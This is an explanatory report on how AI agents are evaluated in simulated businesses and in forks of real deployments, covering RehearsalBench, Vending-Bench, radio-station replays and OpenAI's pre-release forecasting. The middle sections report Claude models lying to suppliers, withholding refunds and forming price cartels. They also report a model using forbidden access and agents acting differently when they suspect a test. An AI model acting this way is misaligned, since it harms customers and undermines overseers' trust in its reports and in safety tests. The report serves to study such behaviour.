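A robot can attempt the same task in simulation and in the physical world, but a company can't make a decision and also see what would have happened without it. For example, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and let an AI voice bot do the work. The staff union then reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed its decision in August. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) use this case in *RehearsalBench* to explain why they test decisions in simulated contact centres, where they can replay the same calls with and without a change.

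The simulator is based on call records from one bank in the first half of 1999. It was checked against the same bank's records for the rest of that year and a US bank's records from 2001 to 2003. The test uses 14 fictional banks created from this simulator. In the first part, each AI model reads 26 weeks of reports about a bank and chooses a plan, such as moving staff to the evening. In the second part, every model forecasts how the same list of changes would affect waiting times, costs and three other outcomes. For each effect, it gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.

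The models also forecast the effects of 33 real changes from information available beforehand. Sixteen were in software teams that adopted AI coding tools, nine in government contact centres, six in randomised workplace trials and two at the US bank. Siddiqui and Perera ranked 12 models on both sets of forecasts, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92. In 89% of pairs of models, the one that scored higher in simulation was also better at forecasting the real changes. The more expensive model was better in 67% of pairs.

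This is encouraging, especially since only a third of the real changes involved contact centres. But the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the models' scores on the real changes were often too close to tell apart with confidence. The result also depends heavily on the two changes at the US bank, without which the correlation falls to 0.73. Siddiqui and Perera had already used that bank's records to check their simulator, so these two changes are a less independent test of the simulator than the others.

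The models' training data might also have included the outcomes of the real cases. Siddiqui and Perera changed names, dates and numbers, but in an early check at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 candidate changes. They then asked each model directly about the outcomes, mixing in questions about changes that had never happened. Where a model's answers suggested that it had been trained on the outcome, they left that case out of its score. When they also left out every case whose source a model had identified, the correlation was still 0.83.

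RehearsalBench gives little evidence about which model would run a real contact centre best, because nobody carried out the models' plans. Models that forecast well did not always plan well. GPT-6 Luna forecast almost as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, but its plans improved on making no change by only 0.7% of total costs, compared with 5% to 7% for Haiku and six other models. Part of the agreement between the two rankings may also reflect how well models judge their own uncertainty, since the scoring penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the result.

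The size of the simulated effects is also uncertain. The models predicted that an AI voice agent would increase repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, but the simulated increase was only 0.10. Siddiqui and Perera count this as an error shared by every model. But the old call records describe ordinary calls, so the simulator's figure depends on assumptions about how customers react to a voice agent. The models' predictions could be closer than that figure to the increase in a real contact centre.

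### The missing comparison for shops

To test whether a shop simulator ranks models correctly, evaluators would need several models to run the same kind of shop in simulation and in reality. Project Vend, Andon Market and the Stockholm café each had one model in charge at a time, so they give no fair real-world ranking to compare with the Vending-Bench leaderboard. The radio stations and the trading accounts did produce live rankings of several models, but for jobs other than running a shop.

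The closest thing to a comparison suggests that a high score in simulation may not carry over to a physical business, but the evidence is very weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of fifteen models in Business Arena's simulated export business, yet the Stockholm café lost money while the same model was in charge. However, a café and an export business need different skills, and Gemini had to deal with the café's launch.

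Even a proper study could make a good simulator look bad, because luck in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them. A standard formula gives the approximate size of this effect:

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of simulated scores × reliability of real scores)

In Business Arena, the reliability was 0.893 for an average of five runs and 0.626 for a single run. Suppose evaluators compared five simulated runs per model with one real shop per model, and the real shop's result was as reliable as a single simulated run. Even if the simulator were perfect, they should expect a correlation between simulated and real results of only about √(0.893 × 0.626), or 0.75. Real shops are probably less predictable than simulated ones, which would lower the correlation further. An evaluator who found a correlation of 0.6 could not tell whether the simulator was wrong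 or chance had hurt some shops' results.

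## Do agents behave differently when they take their surroundings for a simulation?

Running more shops can reduce the effect of luck, but it won't help if agents recognise a simulation and act differently because of it. Since early 2026, Claude models have lied and colluded in Vending-Bench, and some have remarked during their runs that the customers weren't real.

### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench

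The first clear case came in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had promised a simulated customer named Bonnie a $3.50 refund but had not sent it. A slide from Petersson's 2026 talk shows the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. The agent considered telling Bonnie that the payment was on its way, but rejected this as dishonest. It then decided to pay because further emails would take time, but finally skipped the refund "since every dollar matters". Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, reports that the agent's end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

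The same model got a 40% discount from a supplier after telling it that it was the model's only supplier and that the model bought more than 500 units a month from it. In fact, the model also bought from others. According to Inc., the model also claimed to have offers for chips at $0.50 to $0.80, but Andon Labs says it made up those offers.

In Vending-Bench Arena, competing agents share a location and suppliers, and can email, trade with and pay each other. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to coordinate prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 agreed with one of them to charge $3 for bottled water, and raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival ran out of Kit Kats. Of these two actions, only the price agreement would normally be illegal in a real shop.

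An early version of Claude Mythos Preview went further. Andon Labs found it "substantially more aggressive" than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks. The model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed. Anthropic could not provide the final version for this test. In Anthropic's own tests, the final version behaved somewhat better, but few of those tests combined several agents with a long task.

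Conduct did not steadily worsen in later models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model still fixed prices, though less often, and the company found none of the earlier lies or threats. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7 and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. Petersson linked the poor results to Anthropic removing a part of training meant to teach business skills. That training may also have encouraged the misconduct, but comparing two models isn't enough to show this.

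Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable still sent more than twice as many emails about coordination as Opus 4.8.

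In July, Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces with competitors and ignored refund requests, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models. Both findings can be correct, since a model may be honest in short conversations but dishonest during a year of competition. Despite its misconduct, Opus 5 finished the round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

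### Other developers' models and hidden reasoning

Petersson told Latent Space before Opus 4.8 came out that every Anthropic model since Opus 4.6 had behaved this way, while OpenAI's and Google's models almost never did. For example, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and still earned more in Arena.

By the summer, the difference between developers was less clear. In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, behaved similarly to Claude, but more mildly.

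A proposal to form a cartel is visible in an agent's emails, but a broken promise could be a lie or an oversight. Andon Labs identified lies mostly from the models' reasoning, and it can't read the reasoning of Grok or OpenAI's models in the same way. Petersson acknowledged that the better-behaved models might just be better at hiding their misconduct. Andon Labs also found the Opus 4.6 cases by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the transcripts for anything interesting. Such a search will find more when the agent has written down its plan to lie.

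A fairer comparison would count only acts that evaluators can check for every model, such as promising refunds that were never paid or quoting prices that no supplier had offered. A model's reasoning can be misleading even when evaluators can read it. In a separate test described in the Mythos Preview system card, testers wrote an attempt to sabotage AI safety research into an early version's history, and the model sometimes continued it. In 65% of those cases, its output did not match its reasoning.

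### Claude Fable and the simulated refund

During one run, Fable 5 considered keeping money it owed because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This makes it unclear whether its conduct shows how it treats customers whenever money is at stake, or only how it acts when it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Other passages suggest that awareness of the simulation was not the only cause. Opus 4.6's reasoning about Bonnie's $3.50 covered honesty, bad reviews and lost time but did not mention a simulation. Fable called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs suspects that training rewards such conduct and that the models then find ways to justify it. If so, an agent in a real shop could justify the same conduct without believing it was in a simulation.

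Fable also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to. An agent that thought nothing in a simulation mattered would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A simpler explanation is that training teaches models to refuse obvious fraud, but not lies told while haggling, which look like ordinary business.

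Opus 4.8 treated the simulation as a set of rules. It noted that the rules allowed messages between competitors and that agents could report one another for unfair behaviour. It then agreed to a deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited integrity.

### What happens when the agent is told

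Andon Labs tested the effect of simulation awareness more directly by telling the agent in its instructions that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected no one. Backlund said the agent then did even more bad things, which he thought was probably to be expected, but he gave no figures.

The statement changed more than one thing, because an agent could take "your actions affect no one" as permission from its operator, even if it had already worked out that the shop was simulated. To separate these effects, an evaluator could tell one group of agents only that the shop is simulated, and also ask a second group to treat customers as if they were real.

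The system card describes a case in which Mythos Preview treated a test as possible permission. The model had used access it was not supposed to use to find the answers to a programming task. A comment in the task's code mentioned this kind of exploit as an interesting ability to observe, and the model cited the comment as a possible reason the exploit was acceptable.

Other instructions also had strong effects. Agents stopped misbehaving when Andon Labs told them that only their ethics counted towards the score, and milder wording gave results in between. The Arena instructions for Mythos Preview said that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others would be shut down. The results therefore show how these models behave under pressure, which is useful to know because some businesses will write equally aggressive instructions.

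A real customer could also tell an agent that it is in a simulation. One of Latent Space's hosts said he often tells his own agents that something is only a test. The reporters who forged board minutes for the newsroom's vending machine could just as easily have forged a notice that the shop was simulated. Andon Labs put its statement in the agent's instructions, so the same claim from a customer might have less effect.

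### How well can models recognise a test?

Anthropic let an outside partner examine whether early versions of Mythos Preview could tell tests from real use. The partner showed the models records of both and asked which were real. It also counted how often the models said, without being asked, that they might be in a test during tasks where they could sabotage safety research.

| | Mythos Preview (early version) | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
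|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly told tests from real use | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| The same, with tests built another way | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Mentioned a possible test unprompted | 12% | 0% | 16% |

Opus 4.6 never mentioned that it might be in a test, yet it could usually recognise a test when asked. An evaluator who counts only remarks like Fable's will therefore underestimate how often models suspect a simulation. Anthropic accepts that this awareness "substantially" limits what the sabotage tests can show, because the models may behave differently when they have a real opportunity to commit sabotage.

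For a shop owner, the worst error is for the agent to mistake a real customer for a simulated one. The 78% figure doesn't show how common that is, because it combines this error with the opposite one. The records also came from AI research tasks, which may be easier or harder to recognise than a shop.

Comparing transcripts in which models mention being tested with those in which they don't would not show whether awareness of a test causes misconduct. In Anthropic's audits, models spoke most clearly about being tested when the scenarios were most extreme, for example after being told that a hostile AI had stolen them. An extreme scenario can both look fake and provoke unusual behaviour, so awareness and misconduct could appear together even if neither caused the other.

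### Is it like violence in a video game?

Petersson compares the problem to *Grand Theft Auto*, a video game in which players can kill people. Few people worry about a player who does this, because the player knows the victims aren't real. On this reading, an agent that keeps a simulated $3.50 has harmed no one and is playing a game whose only stated goal is money. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin said current models understand their situation well, including whether they are being trained or tested. If he is right, the cartels may be weak evidence of how Claude would run a real shop.

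An agent may also mistake a real shop for a simulation and cheat real people. Petersson said he wouldn't bet on models always telling the two apart. Backlund added that people often tell models in simulations that everything is real. A model that has learned to disbelieve this might also disbelieve it when it is true.

Even rare mistakes could matter. For a real shop,

share of refunds withheld = m × s + (1 − m) × r

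where m is the share of real customers the agent takes for simulated, s is the share of refunds it withholds when it thinks the customer is simulated, and r is the share it withholds when it thinks the customer is real. As an invented example, suppose s is 60% and r is 2%. An agent that never mistakes a real customer for a simulated one withholds 2% of refunds. If it makes this mistake with one customer in twenty, it withholds 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2%, or 4.9%, which is more than twice as many. The video-game comparison is therefore reassuring only if the agent is almost never wrong about real customers.

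Both readings assume that the agent's belief affects what it does. If Opus 4.6 would have kept Bonnie's money in any setting, then s and r are equal and the simulation predicts its real behavior well.

Anthropic takes models' behaviour in tests into account when it assesses risk. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, citing uncertainty created by recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

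### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most direct test would give one model the same decision in a simulation and in a real shop, with identical instructions. A customer asks for $3.50 back for a faulty snack, the agent promises to pay, and the evaluator checks whether the money leaves the account. In the real shop, the operators can pay any customer whom the agent doesn't, so that nobody loses money. The possible results would be:

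| How the agent works | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats only simulated customers and recognises real ones | Many refunds withheld | Almost none withheld |
| It cheats only customers it thinks are simulated, but sometimes misjudges real ones | Many withheld | Some withheld, mostly after a misjudgement |
| Its belief makes no difference | Many withheld | Many withheld |

The evaluator also has to find out whether the agent believed it was in a simulation. Asking during the job could make the agent suspicious, so the evaluator should ask afterwards, though the answer may still be wrong.

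One small shop would take a long time to provide enough cases. Petersson's slides show that Andon Market made 512 sales between early March and 22 June. If one buyer in fifty asked for a refund, that would be about ten requests. An agent that withholds 4.9% of refunds would pay all ten about 60% of the time, and one that withholds 2% would pay all ten about 82% of the time. Seeing all ten paid would therefore hardly distinguish the two agents.

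The evaluator should also vary the agent's risk of being caught. *Deployment Awareness*, an essay on how AI systems could pass safety tests without being safe, argues that a strategic AI cares less about whether something is a test than about whether an action could backfire. Opus 4.8's concern about being reported fits this. The essay also describes an AI that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such an AI could pay every refund in both the simulation and the watched shop. The Arena agents did the opposite and misbehaved where they had good reason to think someone was testing them.

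### The contrast with the real vending machines

The agents that ran real vending machines mostly had the opposite faults. They gave away discounts, approved refunds too easily and made up facts. Refunds tripled during the second phase of Project Vend, whereas Opus 4.7 paid none in the simulation. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that Claude cheats simulated customers and is too generous to real ones.

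But the early live machines ran on older models, from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, and the misconduct began with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 is a better comparison because it ran in both settings. It refused to collude in simulation, and its known faults in the real shops were mostly that it was too generous. Since it behaved fairly similarly in both, much of the contrast may come from changes in the models.

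The incentives differed too. The agent at Anthropic had no competitor that could put it out of business or join it in a cartel. Its customers could complain to it on Slack. They could also tell one another about a refund that never arrived, which simulated customers can't do.

The live agents were not always honest either. Claudius faked an order confirmation, and Luna did not always tell job candidates that it was an AI. Andon Market is a better place than the early vending machines to look for the newer misconduct, because by June it had used Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Counting how many of its promised refunds Luna paid would be more informative than another anecdote.

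### When a real shop looks fake

Real deployments can also contain signs of a simulation. Anthropic's first shop combined real customers with simulated email and staged wholesalers. An agent that noticed this, as Claudius partly did, could reasonably suspect that the customers were fake too.

Some real requests were also strange, such as those for tungsten cubes and a live fish. A designer who wanted a believable simulation would probably have left them out. An agent that treats every odd request as evidence of a test will be wrong most often about unusual customers, including some who need its help.

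Operators can remove some of these signs by giving the agent a working email account and real suppliers. If part of the shop has to stay staged, they can tell the agent which part. They should also make clear that people can get hurt even in a test, since an agent may assume otherwise. Claudius would have been right to conclude that it was being tested, but its customers were still paying with their own money.

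Developers could tell an agent that it is being tested and that the customers are real. This will help only if the agent has reason to believe it, and developers weaken that reason each time they say the same thing in a simulation.

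## Can the history of a real deployment be replayed as a repeatable test?

Andon Labs has started testing agents by copying a real deployment at one moment and continuing the copy in simulation, which it calls forking. Petersson presented the method in his 2026 talk as a way around what he calls the "N=1 problem". A simulation can repeat events, which a real shop can't, but the agent may not believe the simulated events are real. A copy of a shop that has run for months includes a long record of real emails, orders and complaints, which is better evidence that the customers exist than a sentence in the agent's instructions.

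### How a fork works

The evaluator first saves the agent's context at the chosen moment, including its instructions, notes and message history, then copies the environment, such as the inbox, stock records and bank balance. Once the copy starts, software supplies everything that happens next, and the real business is unaffected. The evaluator can load the same copy hundreds of times, with the same model or a different one.

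A copy of a real deployment needs a substitute for every tool that reaches the outside world. If a copied shop agent still had the real credit card and email account, it could order real candles and write to real employees.

Petersson ended his talk with a copy of Andon Market made just before he went on stage. He asked the copied agents on Slack whether they thought they were in a simulation, and one replied that it was running "a very real store". He then demanded that an agent run a command that would delete the files on its computer, and it refused. In his experience, agents that suspect a simulation say so plainly, while the others call it a philosophical question. But their replies are weak evidence, since models can often recognise a test without mentioning it. Petersson also said that forking "dramatically" reduces simulation awareness, but gave no figures.

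*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which deals with agents that repair software, strictly defines how closely a restored copy of an environment must match the original. An environment is forkable for a given number of steps if any fixed series of that many actions has the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, in the copy as in the original. A folder of code can meet this standard because a computer can save and restore every file, but a café can't because nobody can save its customers' moods. A copy of a radio station may come close for the single step in which the agent decides whether to play a song, then differ from the original once listeners react.

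### The radio request, 25 times over

In 2026, Backlink Broadcast, the radio station run by Gemini, played a listener's request for "Erika". Other listeners objected, and on 6 June the agent apologised on air in German. It acknowledged that "Erika" had been the best-known marching song of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces, and that the far right still uses it. It said the song had slipped through as supposed folk music.

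The broadcast showed that an agent can make this mistake but not how often it would, so Andon Labs forked the station and replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. According to Petersson's slides and talk, Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it in about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. In some trials, Gemini's reasoning included the song's history and the need to be careful, but Gemini still played it.

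A record of 0 out of 25 only puts an upper bound of about 11% on the true rate (1 − 0.05^(1/25), the same formula used for weeks without an incident). At that rate, a station that received one such request a week would play about six a year. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 refusals in a row. A real station with one request a week would need almost six years for that, but a fork can supply the trials as fast as the model runs.

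Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. There are enough trials to distinguish it from Opus and GPT, which always refused, but not to tell which of those two is safer.

All 25 trials also began with the same history and the same request, so they measure how consistently a model answers one listener. A model that plays any song described as folk music but otherwise refuses Nazi songs would score 100% or 0%, depending on how the listener worded the request. To learn how a model handles offensive requests in general, an evaluator would have to fork the station at several moments and vary the song, the wording and the listener.

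The replay may also have left out the model that made the original mistake. Android Authority listed the station's model as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the trials used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Andon Labs may have changed the model before the incident, as it updated the Claude station from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 at some point. Testing the original model would help check the copy. If that model refused to play the song in all 25 trials, the copy would probably be missing something that led it to play the song the first time.

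### Choosing the moment to fork

A fork taken after the listeners complained would be useless, because the agent's history would already contain the right answer. In other cases, the best moment to fork depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Mona sent its ten orders to one supplier because the earlier ones had dropped out of its context window. The evaluator could fork the Stockholm café after the fifth order and put the missing messages back into the agent's history. If the agent then stops ordering, the missing messages probably explain the sixth order. But the first five orders are already on their way, so measuring the total cost of the forgetting requires a fork before the first unnecessary order.

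*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) draws this distinction and warns against mixing the two. If the evaluator deletes four of the orders from the history but leaves all five deliveries on the way, the agent will receive goods it has no record of buying. We could learn little about the real café from its reaction.

### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

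The largest study of replay used chat conversations rather than shops. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether OpenAI could forecast a new model's misbehaviour from conversations with an older one. They cut off each recorded ChatGPT conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools, and the share of bad replies served as the forecast. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations.

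The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model was in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had made their method look better.

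Where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had previously made models misbehave, was right in seven of the 13 (54%), about the same as chance. The difference is large, but at most four of these cases came from GPT-5.4. The others came from earlier releases, for which the researchers made the predictions in retrospect.

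Predicting the size of a rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, coming closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for eight of them.

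The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why such forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recorded conversations. Because the same model had produced the history, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had copied the real set-up perfectly, forecasts based on GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at worst. Using another model's history therefore added limited error here, but the researchers simulated only one reply in each conversation, whereas a shop agent inherits months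 of its predecessor's decisions.

When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 also classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). It correctly identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

### Replaying an agent's tools

A chat reply can be regenerated without changing anything else, but an agent also edits files, sends requests and spends money. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls.

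They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. The model that simulated the tools could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool results. It also had read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared the real ending of each session with a simulated one and had to pick which was real. Without these resources, the simulated ending fooled the judge in 11.6% of pairs. With all of them, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

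A shop could supply some of the same materials. If the new agent writes to the same wholesaler about the same product, the simulator can reuse the recorded answer. But the recording becomes less useful as the new agent's choices diverge from the old one's. If the agent approaches another wholesaler or offers half the price, no recorded answer exists. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) say that evaluators may replay what a person did but must not use the recording to infer how that person would have responded to something else. After the agent departs from the recording in this way, the supplier's replies are simulated, as they are in Vending-Bench.

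### How real does the simulated part look?

Researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme have measured how recognisable simulated tests are. They used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents tool results while looking for misbehaviour in another model. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor the standing instructions and tool definitions of deployed agents, along with real code.

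Their measure, the realism win rate, works like the judge's task in OpenAI's study. A judge model compares the record of a test with that of a real session and picks which is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the test. If the researchers compare one test with 25 real sessions and the judge picks the test in eight of those pairs, the test's win rate is 32%.

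In 50 tests, the auditor gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming task that it couldn't solve honestly, to see whether it would cheat. With the real materials, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the lower realism of the other tests had apparently not distorted the estimate of this model's tendency to cheat. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary. A model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

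Better materials helped much less when the scenario was suspicious. In a test where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised it to 15.0% alone and to 19.3% with the real materials added. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. A request for a Nazi marching song could therefore make an agent suspicious both in the real radio station and in a perfect copy of it.

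In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran the tested model inside a real coding harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, though the auditor still invented the events. Using the harness raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Each model judged its own tests, so part of the difference may be because newer models are better at spotting fakes.

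They also had the auditor revise each of its actions after criticism from a copy of the tested model. Combining this with the real harness gave the highest win rate for every model, though GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. But the revisions sometimes steered the auditor away from what it was supposed to test. Evaluators who fork a shop could have the same problem, because the most believable simulated customer will usually buy a coffee and leave, even when the evaluator needs one who forges board minutes.

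### What happens after the fork

Petersson said that it is "absolutely impossible" for a model to know that it is in a simulation for the first few turns after a fork, but he made no such claim about later turns. The other studies suggest that realism fades as the simulated part gets longer. OpenAI's replays, which added one reply to a real conversation, were about as hard to recognise as real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues also simulated whole coding sessions from only the user's real first message, and neither of their techniques, used alone, reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

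An evaluator could measure how a fork's realism fades by showing a judge the same fork after one, ten and a hundred steps. The results would be most trustworthy before the judge starts to recognise the copy. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, so forks are probably better suited to testing single decisions than annual profits.

The simulated customers also have their usual faults, such as being too polite and too clear about what they want. In a fork, the agent may notice the switch from real customers to simulated ones, because its history shows how the real customers wrote.

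### Inheriting another model's decisions

If Andon Labs put GPT in control of a copy of the café from when Gemini ran it, GPT would inherit Gemini's decisions, as it did in the real café. This test could show what happens after a change of model, but not which model would have built the better café from the beginning.

Gemini's old messages might also influence GPT's decisions. If the history shows the agent agreeing to a 99% discount, GPT might treat such discounts as company policy. To check, an evaluator could fork the café once from Gemini's period and once from GPT's, then give both models the same discount request in both copies. If GPT refuses in both and Gemini agrees in both, the difference probably lies in the models. If both models agree only in the copy with Gemini's history, the history is the more likely cause.

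Forking could also improve the evidence about Luna's late employee. A fork from the day of the third late arrival, before any staff member had mentioned the handbook, could show which models remember the rule unprompted. But each trial would have to run for several simulated weeks, and by then the copy might no longer be convincing.

### What a copy leaves out

A fork copies the records of a business but not its goods, rooms or people. The café's copied stock list may include fresh tomatoes, but in the fork they will spoil at whatever rate the software sets. The copied shop agent has old security-camera images, but somebody would have to generate any new ones. A fork also can't show whether anyone would come to the café for breakfast.

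Forks therefore work best for decisions whose results appear immediately in the records, such as playing a song or sending a $3.50 refund. They can also only repeat situations that have already happened. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a single shop will produce far fewer than 200,000 messages in a year. For rare dangers, an evaluator still has to invent the scenario, though a fork can provide a realistic setting for it.

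### The people in the record

The history of a real deployment contains people's personal information, so OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats and business accounts. Software removed identifying details, and the researchers published only totals. These exclusions narrow what the forecasts cover, since people who refuse to share their data may use the model differently.

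Removing names protects people less in a small shop. Andon Market has so few employees that anyone who knows the shop could recognise the one who kept arriving late. An evaluator could change more details, but altered dates or job titles may contradict other parts of the history and reveal that it is a copy. Employees may also accept that a shop keeps attendance records without agreeing to let evaluators replay those records hundreds of times, with one model after another deciding whether to fire those employees. Operators should ask for that permission separately and leave out anyone who refuses.

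Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues received some real coding sessions for internal use only, so they could not publish them with the rest of their materials. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. They were still right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, so outside evaluators can use public records to run a weaker version of the same test.
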